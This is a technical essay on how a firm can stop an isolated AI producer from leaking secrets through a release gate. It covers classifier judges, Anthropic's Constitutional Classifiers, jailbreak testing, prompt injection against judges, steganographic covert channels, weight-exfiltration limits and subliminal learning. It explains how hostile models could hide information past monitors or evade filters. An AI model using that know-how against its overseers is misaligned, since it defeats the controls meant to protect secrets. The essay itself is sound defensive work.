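The approval program has no independent figure to compare with the message. To decide whether the order of the benches reveals the failure, the firm needs a person or a classifier based on a language model to judge what the message means. Signing and transfer still ensure that the office network receives exactly the message that passed approval, whether or not the approval was right.

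Some guards accept complex documents as well as fixed messages. AFRL's *X-ARBITOR* announces a guard from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that handles Microsoft Office and PDF files. Owl Cyber Defense says the usual method is recursive decomposition, in which software breaks a document into simpler elements until standard filters can inspect each one. NIST has a matching enhancement, AC-4(13), which Open Security Architecture lists as decomposition into "policy-relevant subcomponents".

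Splitting a document into parts and filtering each one works well for a report that contains a spreadsheet with a picture in it, because each part has its own format and its own filter. When the software reaches a paragraph of English, it could split the paragraph into sentences or words, but these may reveal a secret only in combination. A guard's ability to process Word files is therefore not evidence that it can judge what the sentences in them reveal.

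Williams and colleagues expected that some complex data would always need manual review. The technical stages are still useful if a person takes over the approval. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* notes that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and get worse as the data gets longer or arrives more often. Rebuilding gives the engineer a short plain text with nothing hidden in the file format, so she can focus on what it means.

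The firm could also turn part of the message back into a form, with one field for the first bench and one for the second. With three benches, only six ordered pairs are possible, so the schema check is effective again. But the approval program still can't determine whether "3, then 1" reveals the failure, so a person would have to decide that in advance.

### When a stage fails

A gate protects secrets only if it holds items whenever it can't finish checking them. Engineers call this failing securely. In the firm's pipeline, the transfer program sends a file only if it finds a record of approval from every stage. If filters instead reported only problems, and the program sent any file without a reported problem, a filter that crashed would let everything through.

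AC-4(29) requires the orchestration engine to confirm that each filter ran without errors and in the right order. csc-esa distinguishes an error, such as a filter that stops unexpectedly, from a filter's decision to reject an item under the policy. The file stays on the high side in both cases, but staff should respond differently, because a rejection indicates a problem with one item, while a crash indicates a problem with the filter and puts its other recent decisions in doubt.

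Crashes may be deliberate. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* lists attempts to cause an insecure failure as a threat to a cross-domain solution, and it advises operators not to keep running one in a degraded state if they can't guarantee that its filters and audit functions work. If a filter repeatedly crashes on one producer's files, the firm should stop accepting files from that producer until someone finds the cause.

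The same guidance notes that blocking may be undesirable where availability matters most, and suggests an urgent alert and an alternative system in that case. For the firm, the alternative might be a purchasing clerk who reads the stock figure on the isolated network and telephones the supplier. Because the call bypasses the gate, the clerk needs to follow the same rule and give the supplier only one number, a multiple of ten, once a week, without explaining why the firm needs valves.

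Error messages need similar care. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* says that failed operations should give users no security-related feedback, mainly because of what people on the low side might learn. The same argument applies to the producer. A message naming the forbidden term and the field where the search program found it would help a careless producer correct its mistake, but it would also show a hostile one what the filter looks for.

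Even a bare "held" can help if the producer may try again. Suppose a filter misses 5 per cent of the ways of wording a forbidden message, and each new wording has the same independent chance of passing. After $n$ attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

This is 14 per cent after three attempts and 64 per cent after twenty. The real figures may be lower, because new wordings of one message are unlikely to be fully independent. Even so, an error rate per attempt is of little use unless the gate also limits the number of attempts.

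The firm can send the full error report to staff on the isolated network, tell the producer only that the file was "held", and allow it one or two more attempts. If the filters sit in a diode sandwich, the producer doesn't receive even the "held" message. GCSB requires a trusted source other than the originator to review anything a filter marks as suspicious before it crosses, so the producer should not be able to clear its own file.

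On the office network, the agent should not be able to tell a crash from a rejection. The gate can't stop it from noticing that Friday's order form is missing. The purchasing manager can give it a standing instruction for those weeks, such as ordering the usual forty valves, so that it never needs to ask why the form didn't arrive.

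## Language models as filters

A standing instruction can replace a missing valve order, but not advice such as "Run bench 3 before bench 1". The pipeline's schema check and term search can do little to filter such prose. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy in language models, notes that measures based on word overlap often miss private content that a model paraphrases or infers. In *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for leaks between AI agents, 82 per cent of detected leaks were leaks of meaning, such as paraphrases. Designers therefore filter prose with classifiers that learn from examples, which they now often build from language models.

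### Scores and thresholds

A learned classifier gives each output $y$ a score $s(y)$, usually between 0 and 1. The score is higher when the output looks more like forbidden material. The gate compares the score with a threshold $t$ and holds the output if

$$s(y) \ge t$$

Suppose the firm's producer writes 10,000 messages a month and 100 of them break the release rule. With assumed numbers, the choice of threshold might look like this:

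| Threshold | False releases (of 100 forbidden) | False holds (of 9,900 harmless) | Share of held messages that are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 20 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 100 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 400 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1,200 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4,000 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 prevents six false releases and causes 800 more false holds, or about 133 for each secret kept in. The change is worthwhile only if the firm considers one false release worse than 133 false holds. Lowering it again to 0.1 causes over 900 more false holds for each additional secret kept in. Only a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once.

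Only six of the 806 messages that score between 0.3 and 0.5 are forbidden, so the score in this example is not a probability. Scores are often too high in this way when developers train a classifier on examples in which forbidden content is much more common than in real traffic. The firm therefore has to choose its threshold by counting errors on its own messages.

A threshold published for another purpose may not suit a release gate. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a method for auditing the privacy of AI agents, in which a judge (a language model that assesses text) scores leaks from 1 to 10 and flags only scores of 9 or more. An auditor who wants to count clear leaks may prefer such a high threshold, but a gate that used it would release everything that scored 8.

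### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented filters of this kind guard Anthropic's Claude models against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the training:

1. Developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One version allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids advice on acquiring restricted chemicals.
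2. A language model that has not learned to refuse requests writes example questions and answers of both kinds.
3. Other programs multiply the examples by paraphrasing and translating them, and add simulated attempts to get past the filters.
4. Developers train one language model to classify what users send in and another to classify what Claude writes.

The output classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the reply once the score passes the threshold. This lets users read a reply while Claude is still writing it. The firm's gate can wait for the whole message, which avoids a fault found in Anthropic's tests. A mistake in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged a reply, which made it seem that one tester had beaten the system.

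The researchers first limited false holds, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. On one collection of chat conversations, for example, the filters could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate. A firm with secrets would probably start instead by deciding how many false releases it can tolerate, then accept the false holds that follow.

Human testers tried to get detailed answers to a fixed list of forbidden questions, ten in 2025 and eight in the later work. An automatic grader compared the answers they got with those of a model without safeguards.

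| | Prototype (2025) | Revised version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters | 0.05% |
| Human adversarial testing | Over 3,000 hours | None; automated tests only | 1,736 hours |
| Outcome | No report answered all ten questions in even half the full detail | The guarded model refused over 95% of attacks | One attack answered more than five questions in at least half the full detail; none answered all eight |

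The abstract of the 2025 paper gives both the 3,000 hours and the 0.38 per cent, but these figures describe different systems. People spent the 3,000 hours testing a version that refused almost half of ordinary traffic. The 0.38 per cent is for a revised version, which increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, whose classifiers read each reply together with the conversation that led to it. A linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal numbers, checks everything. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced those numbers. About 5.5 per cent of traffic goes on to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The first stage can have a low threshold for flagging because it only refers cases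 to the second.

The classifiers in this system use 3.5 per cent as much compute as those in the team's rebuilt version of the older design. The rebuilt version refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, so most of the drop in the refusal rate from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent did not come from the new architecture. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the rebuilt version. This gain in robustness is uncertain because, with only one finding, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the new rate extends to about 0.028 per thousand, which is above the rebuilt version's rate.

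All these figures come from Anthropic's own researchers. The researchers also report that their bounty programme found no attack that extracted fully detailed answers to all the questions from an intermediate version, but expert testers outside the programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort. Hours of testing are therefore weak evidence of a filter's strength without some measure of the testers' skill.

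### Harmful subjects and confidential facts

Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whichever company's model writes them, so one constitution can serve every customer. The firm's gate, however, has to find facts that are sensitive only because of what the firm is keeping secret. A list of forbidden subjects can't do this, because the same sentence about a valve can be public or confidential depending on its source. The secrets also change, so last month's classifier was trained without examples of this week's failure on bench 1.

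The standard for a successful defence also differs. Sharma and colleagues argue that an amateur weapon-maker needs reliable, detailed answers to most of the steps in a long process, so they measure whether an attack works on nearly every question. A competitor may need only one answer, such as which prototype failed. The prototype filter's results look weaker by that stricter standard. If half the full detail counts as an answer, four of the 113 reports answered even the most resistant of the ten questions, and more than 30 answered the easiest. The researchers believe many of these answers were less useful than their scores indicate, because testers mostly exploited the grading.

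Ready-made safety filters do poorly when sensitivity depends on context. *Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Llama Guard 4 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, on the answers of 13 language models. The filters had to recognise inferences about people's private attributes, damage to reputations and dangerous misinformation. Their average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.01 and 0.17 out of a possible 1. Other language models supplied the reference judgements, and none of the content was an organisation's secret. The result is therefore only a warning against assuming that a general safety filter will recognise confidential facts.

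### Tests on confidential text

Judges do much better when researchers design them for a particular kind of leak. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, studied AI agents that pass summaries to one another in invented office scenarios. A summary might include a private appointment that the next agent needed to plan around but should not mention. The researchers built a detector that matched known phrases and a judge that could also label paraphrases and broader hints. They fixed the judge's threshold on outputs that people had labelled, before looking at new ones. In the setting they audited, the judge caught 97.8 per cent of GPT-5-mini's leaks and 94.9 per cent of DeepSeek-R1-32B's, and over 97 per cent of the outputs it flagged were real leaks.

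The judge in AgentLeak caught 92.6 per cent of leaks and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of harmless text. The researchers tuned its threshold to 0.72 on 200 extracts, half of which contained leaks. At the same error rates, on the firm's assumed traffic, the judge would catch about 93 of 100 forbidden messages a month and hold about 614 harmless ones. Only 13 per cent of the held messages would contain a secret, compared with 94 per cent of the text it flagged in the benchmark.

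*Keep Security!* (2025) tests whether models obey instructions to keep parts of a meeting confidential. Its judge receives a summary of the confidential discussion and answers only "true" or "false" when asked whether a reply discloses it. The researchers report that the judge agreed perfectly with human annotators. This is the easiest version of the task, because someone has already isolated the secret and written it down for the judge.

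Judges have more trouble with partial disclosure. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), which tests software controls on what agents can do, describes a reply containing record counts that helped narrow down hidden email addresses. One judge classed the reply as disclosing protected content, another classed it as revealing only the existence or category of the data, and an exact-match test found nothing. The release rule would have to specify which classification is correct. The difficulty is similar to the firm's with the order of the benches.

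These tests used invented secrets, and Wang and colleagues did not include an attacker in theirs. Research on documents with genuine official markings still relies largely on archives, such as the US diplomatic cables used in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026). The good results therefore apply best to a careless producer whose secrets the firm can list.

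### Text that addresses the judge

A language model receives its instructions and the text it must assess as one stream of tokens, so that text can contain instructions to the model. At the firm, these could come from the producer or from a supplier's email that the producer quoted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have repeatedly bypassed markers that separate instructions from data, as well as detectors that look for planted instructions. The paper conjectures that such defences inside a model will always fail against these attackers.

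The usual reply is to restrict what the judge can do. It gets no tools, and ordinary software treats any answer other than "pass" as "hold". Anthropic's output classifier is restricted further. It was trained to produce a number at each token, so it writes no text.

Some published designs let the judge output more than a gate should allow. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) tests judges that look for personal data in a model's reasoning. Each judge returns a true-or-false verdict, a confidence figure and replacement text. If the firm's gate released that text, the judge would become a second producer. The transfer program should therefore send only the exact message that the other stages checked.

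Restricting a model's output also protects a gate less than it protects an agent. When FIDES limits a quarantined model to answering yes or no, hostile text can influence only one bit of what the agent does next. At a gate, that bit decides whether the message is released. The restriction stops hostile text from making the model do anything else, but it doesn't ensure that the verdict is correct. A mistaken "pass" does little harm only if something else must also approve the message.

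### Shared blind spots

A judge and a producer from the same model family were probably trained on much of the same data. If the producer doesn't detect that the order of the benches reveals the failure, the judge may miss it too. The obvious remedy is to use a judge from another developer.

There is little direct evidence on how much this helps. In a related test, Holtzman and West (*Can You Keep a Secret?*, 2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked them to write a story. A second model then had to choose which of two stories came from a given secret, so guessing would be right half the time. The word never appeared in the story, but the subject and imagery often revealed it.

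| Writer | Same model reads | Claude Opus 4.6 reads | DeepSeek V3.2 reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 87% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 78% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 43% | 50% |

Opus found more than DeepSeek did, both in its own stories and in DeepSeek's, so the reader's ability seems to have mattered more here than whether it came from another model family. Neither model did better than chance on GPT-5.4's stories. The task was easier than the gate's in one respect, because each reader knew which secret to look for.

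A different kind of detector may help more than a different brand of model. Cunningham and colleagues found, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from adversarial testing, that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. The probe and classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers did. However, a probe needs access to the producer's internal activations, so the firm could not use one with most models that it could rent through an outside service.

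AgentLeak reports that its judges agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.82 to 0.87, and takes this as a sign that the choice of judge matters little. Close agreement also means that a second judge rarely changes the outcome. The firm has to measure separately how often two checks fail together before it counts them as two safeguards.

### A judge that knows the secrets

A judge with no information about the failure on bench 1 can't recognise a message that reveals it. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, show that searching without a reference can produce many false alarms. They planted invented 16-character codes in language models and collected 26,854 outputs. A detector that looked only for text in the shape of a code flagged 11,400 of them. It caught every real leak, as its design guaranteed, but 4,974 of the flagged outputs contained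 the wrong code, so its precision was 56 per cent. Comparing each code with the true one removes these false alarms.

*If Agents Were Angels* provides another reason to give the gate access to the secrets. In four of 1,065 trials, an agent's final answer contained an exact protected email address that the agent had never received. It had worked out the address from a person's name and the organisation's usual address format. Software that tracks labels would find no confidential input, but a check against the real address would catch the answer.

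But a judge that holds the secrets is sensitive too. Its prompt, logs, explanations and any weights trained on those secrets carry the highest label of any secret it holds. It may hold more secrets than any one producer. If the firm keeps its pump and valve projects apart, the judge needs both sets of secrets to stop one project's producer from revealing the other project's secrets. The firm should run the judge on the isolated network and let only its verdict reach the next stage. This requires little extra when the producer already runs there, but it excludes judges that an outside company hosts.

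The firm can reduce the secret material the judge holds by giving it fingerprints of the secrets instead of the secrets themselves. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) notes that data-loss-prevention products already match outgoing data against signatures of known sensitive material. A common fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from a text but hard to turn back into the text. The gate hashes each part number or passage in a message and compares the results with its list of fingerprints.

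Hashes work well for passwords, account numbers and copied sentences. But if a secret has few possible values, anyone who obtains its hash can try them all. Eight attempts would reveal which of the eight prototypes failed. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this, but then the firm must protect the key. Hashes also fail on paraphrases, since "the seal on bench 1 failed at 38 bar" and "bench 1 lost its seal just below 40" have unrelated hashes. *SoK* mentions proposals to compare embeddings, which are close together for texts with similar meanings, but someone who stole the embeddings might recover part of the original text. For secrets that a message can express in many ways, the firm still needs a protected judge with access to them.

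### Holding an item or authorising its release

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a design for software built around AI agents in which an outgoing filter can remove sensitive content from a message, block the message and return it to the sender for revision, or refer it to a person. Referral is the safest option for the firm's prose, because returning a message for revision helps a hostile producer learn what the filter detects, and the words left after redaction may still reveal the secret.

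The evidence supports using a language model to hold suspicious messages. It can catch paraphrases that the term search misses. If every message must also pass the fixed checks and the engineer's review, a model that can only hold messages adds no false releases, as long as the engineer doesn't check less carefully because of it. Its mistakes then take up time, and the firm can set the threshold according to how many extra messages the engineer can examine.

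Authorising release is much harder. Wang and colleagues measured a 94.9 per cent detection rate for one model's leaks. Even at that rate, about five of the firm's 100 forbidden messages a month would reach the office network. That estimate assumes that the producer is careless and that someone has described the secrets accurately to the judge. None of these tests gives a rate that the firm could rely on if the producer adapts to the judge.

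Wang and colleagues got better results with explicit rules than with vague guidance. When each item came with a correct list of permitted audiences, taken from the test's answer key, none of 48 outputs leaked for either main model. When they corrupted the lists, 44 of 48 outputs leaked. A correct list helps only if someone has already decided who may know each fact. For "Run bench 3 before bench 1", the firm still needs its engineer to make that decision, either when the message arrives or in advance for every order of benches that the producer may recommend.

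## Hidden information in permitted outputs

Suppose the engineer approves "Run bench 3 before bench 1" because the order of the benches reveals nothing confidential that week. The producer could have given the same advice in other ways, such as writing "Run bench 1 after bench 3", adding a reason, or sending the message ten minutes later. If something in the confidential files determines which version it picks, a reader who knows how it picks can learn something about those files from the choice, even though the message doesn't mention it. The filters pass the message because every version is permitted.

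Security researchers call this steganography, the hiding of one message inside another, innocent-looking one. It requires a producer that works against the gate, not just a careless one. The gate can't detect the reason for a choice of wording, so the firm has to consider how much hidden information could get through this way.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on his private data. If the program does its job badly, the wrong results give him evidence for a complaint, but there will generally be no sign if it passes his data to the program's owner. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it can't send information to anyone except the customer.

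Lampson listed the ways he could think of for information to leave the program. Several used files and other storage that the program shared with its owner. Another was the bill, which the owner has to receive and whose contents the program can affect. The last was the speed of the shared computer, which the program can affect and other programs can observe. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because it exists to carry information to the owner. He kept "covert channel" for paths like the computer's speed, though later writers use the term more broadly. At the firm, an approved message resembles the bill, and its arrival time resembles the computer's speed.

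Forbidding the program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson thought this impractical. Restricting the form of the bill could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To stop it entirely, he proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. Purchase orders let customers write their own bills in this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the total, and the vendor can refuse the order.

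The approval stage for valve orders masks the producer in the same sense, but the firm has no second source that could mask it for advice about the benches.

To mask the computer's speed, the operating system would have to slow the program down or create false activity. Lampson noted that this could take substantial resources, and that a customer who could accept some leakage might prefer to limit the capacity of the covert channels. US government guidance later took the same approach.

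### Limits in bits per second

The Department of Defense (1985) published its criteria for trusted computers in a standard known as the Orange Book. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, suggests how fast a channel can be before it matters:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel counts as "high" bandwidth. Many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal displayed it.
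- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings, because removing it could be very costly.
- Above 0.1 bits per second, the system should be able to record the channel's use wherever possible.

The National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide to covert channels, reproduced in *The Rainbow Books*, concedes that the values of 0.1 and 1 were "not justified based on any specific policy". It gives two examples to show that the right limit depends on the secret. In one, a computer holds 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take around 200 seconds to leak one image and would leak less than 0.2 per cent of the collection in an hour, a threat the guide considers negligible.

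In the other example, a computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a key in under 11 minutes, so an attacker could use it for most of the eight hours. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, 5 million times lower than in the first example, so that a key would expire before all of it had leaked.

Modern guidance is still only to limit covert channels. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* states that a cross-domain solution that handles complex data "can only reduce the bandwidth of covert data channels".

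### Measuring a leak

Quantitative information flow is the part of security theory that measures how much an observer learns about a secret. Let $S$ be the secret and $O$ everything the observer sees. Her uncertainty about the secret beforehand is its entropy,

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability she gives to each possible value. The leakage is the amount by which seeing $O$ reduces that uncertainty on average:

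$$\text{leakage} = H(S) - H(S \mid O)$$

If each of the firm's eight prototypes is equally likely to have failed, the uncertainty about which one failed is 3 bits. An answer that narrows the candidates to four leaves 2 bits, so it leaks 1 bit. The competitor who combined three such answers learned all 3 bits.

Another measure is based on the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. It is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which that chance rises. A rise from one in eight to one in four is again 1 bit. The two measures can differ a lot when some values are much more likely than others, and the second is more useful for passwords, where one correct guess is enough.

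Neither measure can exceed $\log_2 n$ bits if the observer can see only $n$ different outputs. To calculate this ceiling, the firm has to count everything visible, including times and missing messages. Suppose the agent receives a stream of identical messages, each one or two minutes after the last. The number of different histories that end with a message after $t$ minutes is

$$N(t) = N(t-1) + N(t-2)$$

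This number grows by a factor of about 1.618 a minute, so the timing alone can carry $\log_2 1.618 \approx 0.69$ bits a minute. The 1993 guide applies the same kind of calculation to the Secure Xenix operating system and finds about 48 bits per second for one channel and 0.5 for another.

For prose the ceiling is too high to help. The 500-character message in the pipeline could carry 3,000 bits if any string of characters were acceptable, but a hostile producer also has to write something sensible. Suppose this leaves it 0.1 hidden bits per token. A service that sends 10,000 answers a day, each of 1,000 tokens, could then leak

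$$0.1 \times 1{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ bits} = 125 \text{ kilobytes a day}$$

This is about 20,000 words of plain text. It averages 11.6 bits per second, over ten times the rate that the Orange Book found acceptable in most settings. The figure of 0.1 is an assumption, and the real rate depends on how freely the producer may write. Even at a hundredth of the assumed rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in under 40 minutes. At the assumed rate, the identity of the failed prototype fits in 30 tokens.

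### A hardware cap on outgoing data

Model weights are much larger than secrets such as emails or source code. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that their size makes them easier to protect. A limit on the total data leaving an AI company's servers might stop even an attacker who controlled every server from taking the weights, while leaving room for normal answers.

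The idea now appears in a draft standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out requirements for Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand the most important operations of the most capable state attackers. The draft comes from a task force that brings together AI companies, security specialists and government representatives, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

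The draft keeps the most sensitive weights in Weight Enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Hardware at an enclave's boundary limits how many bits can leave per second, whatever they contain, so the limit holds even if every filter fails. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security measures.

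The time needed to steal something is its size in bits divided by the cap:

| Secret | Size | At 1 Mbit/s | At 10 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a very large model | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 25 years |
| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 140 gigabytes | 13 days | 3.5 years |
| A long report in plain text | 125 kilobytes | 1 second | 100 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 0.0003 seconds | 0.026 seconds |

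These times assume that the thief can use the whole cap. The lower cap would still leave room for the service in the earlier example. At about four bytes per token, 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens come to 40 megabytes a day, or an average of 3.7 kbit/s.

Under a bandwidth cap that would make the weights take 25 years to leak, the key could still leak in under a thirtieth of a second. The draft implies this limitation, because it assumes that the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary" and calls for other controls where they are not. It does not set the actual bandwidth limits. RAND, a US research organisation, makes a similar point about algorithmic insights, such as ways to train models more efficiently, which can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as conversations. The firm could use a cap to protect a model it had fine-tuned on its test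 reports, but not to keep the failure on bench 1 secret.

The draft also suggests ways to send less. An operator can combine many results into one or strip thinking tokens, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Either step leaves less text in which to hide information. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-token answer, stripping the reasoning removes nine-tenths of the text. The consumer loses an explanation that might have revealed a mistake, but staff inside the enclave can still read it.

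Another suggestion is to send only high-level experiment plans to less capable models outside the enclave. Those models write their own code, so the stronger model influences the code only through a short plan. However, a weaker model may carry out the plan badly. In the draft, these weaker models still run on the network without outside connections, whereas the firm's agent is connected to the internet, so releasing the same plan is riskier at the firm.

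*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes a way to save bandwidth without shortening the answers. The operator trains a weak model, whose theft it could tolerate, to imitate the strong one, and puts copies of the weak model on both sides of the boundary. The copies make the same predictions, so the sender only has to transmit corrections. This allows a lower upload limit, but the consumer still receives the same words, including any information hidden in the choice of words.

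### Subliminal learning

Information can also pass through innocent-looking outputs without anyone trying to hide it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which one language model, the teacher, passes a trait to another, the student, through training data that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

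1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Software discards any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) extended this to skills, conditional behaviour and cheating. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared student models from two families, trained on the same million number sequences.

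| Trait of the teacher | Training data | Student with the same base model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for cats | Number sequences | Named cats in 57–80% of answers | A few per cent for a student from another family |
| Counting letters | Answers to unrelated requests | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number sequences and the teacher's probabilities | French in 23.5% of such cases | 0% with male names |
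| Cheating at computer chess | Number sequences and the teacher's probabilities | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

In the last two rows, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each point, which carry much more information than the text does. In another test, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a rule that no model could have seen before. A student trained on filtered probabilities from unrelated text accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. A student trained on text alone learned the format of the answers but accounted for none of the variation.

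That arbitrary rule is the closest thing in these experiments to a company secret. The other results concern preferences, skills and habits, and do not show that a student can recover a particular confidential fact. The firm's gate should still release only text, not the producer's probabilities.

Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. Cloud and colleagues found that it largely required a teacher and student with the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between small models that shared neither their starting weights nor the order of their training data. Among the runs in which a student beat every control, however, the median gain was only 0.8 percentage points for these pairs, compared with 35.3 points when teacher and student were the same model.

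*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors, which are fixed sets of numbers added to a model's internal activity. Researchers can often induce a trait by adding such a vector. Traits they could not induce this way, such as a preference for raccoons, also did not transfer. Vectors from one model were less reliable at predicting another model's text, which fits the weaker transfer between models.

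Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it when they used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one setting, a student named wolves in about 50 per cent of answers when those instructions matched the ones in training and in 13 per cent when the researchers left them out, compared with 9 per cent before training. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small model when they trained all the weights, so full fine-tuning is not a dependable safeguard.

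Using a student from another model family does not fully remove the risk either. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites earlier work in which traits passed between families through ordinary language, the kind of text the firm's producer writes.

Checking each output separately may also be useless against this effect. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies but no connection to their neighbours. The random numbers preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in three versions of Pythia, a family of small open models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another family, OLMo. Where frequencies carry the trait, no single item contains it, so a gate that examines one item at a time cannot detect it.

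An agent that only reads the producer's answers does not learn from them in this way. The danger arises if the firm saves a year of approved answers and uses them to fine-tune the model on its office network. The answers may all be harmless to read, yet the new model could acquire a habit the firm doesn't want, or one that appears only in certain circumstances. This is mainly a threat to integrity. The firm should therefore require separate approval for training on the answers, and test the trained model before the agent relies on it.

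### What each defence removes

Most defences against hidden information give the producer fewer choices. They differ in how much they take from the consumer as well:

| Defence | Hidden capacity that remains | What the consumer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list of $n$ answers | At most $\log_2 n$ bits per answer | Any answer not on the list |
| Canonical rewording by a separate system | The choice of what to say, but not how to say it | Nuance, and accuracy if the system misreads the message |
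| Rounding | At most $\log_2$ of the number of values left | Precision |
| Release at fixed times | None in the timing, if something always goes out | Speed |
| Limits on volume | A share in proportion to the volume left | Long or frequent answers |

Slight rounding can remove much of an output's capacity to carry hidden information with little loss of accuracy. An exact order for 0 to 200 valves has 201 possible values, so it can carry 7.7 bits. Rounding to the nearest ten cuts this to 4.4 bits and changes the order by at most 5 valves. Rounding to the nearest fifty cuts it to 2.3 bits, but the order can be off by as many as 25 valves.

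Canonical rewording gives all messages with the same meaning the same wording. If the producer has 1,000 equally good ways to phrase some advice, reducing them to one removes about 10 bits of hidden capacity. The rebuilding stage of the pipeline does this exactly for order forms. For prose, the firm could have a separate language model rewrite each message, but the new wording would probably still depend on the original wording, so the firm could not say exactly how much capacity the rewrite removes. The rewriting model should also keep nothing from one message to the next, in line with Lampson's rule that a confined program must have no memory. A second check has to confirm that the meaning has survived, for example that "the visit can wait" has not become "cancel the visit".

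Random delays make timing harder to read, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can get information through a noisy channel however weak the signal is, though perhaps very slowly. Adding noise by randomising the clocks that programs could see slowed one VAX computer system by only 5 to 6 per cent, according to the 1993 guide. A fixed schedule gives stronger protection. If the gate sends one message every hour, using a blank one when it has nothing to release, the arrival times reveal nothing, but an urgent warning may have to wait almost an hour.

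Even when the list of permitted answers is short, the firm needs to limit how many answers are released. With 50 permitted answers, each choice can carry 5.6 bits, so a hostile producer could leak a 256-bit key in 46 answers. This takes about an hour at 1,000 answers a day, but more than two days at 20 a day, which could give the firm time to change the key. These limits do little to protect the identity of the failed prototype, which is only 3 bits and could be leaked in one answer. To protect a secret that small, the firm has to keep it from the producer or let a trusted program determine the answer, as it does for the valve order.

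Human reviewers can't see hidden information either, and even a specialist who suspects a leak may be unable to prove it. According to the 1993 guide, auditors generally can't discover what someone leaked through a covert channel, because the leaker can encrypt it first, and they can't tell real information from noise just by looking at the records. The SL5 draft asks people to review incoming data that its filters have quarantined, but its cap on outgoing data works without anyone reading that data.

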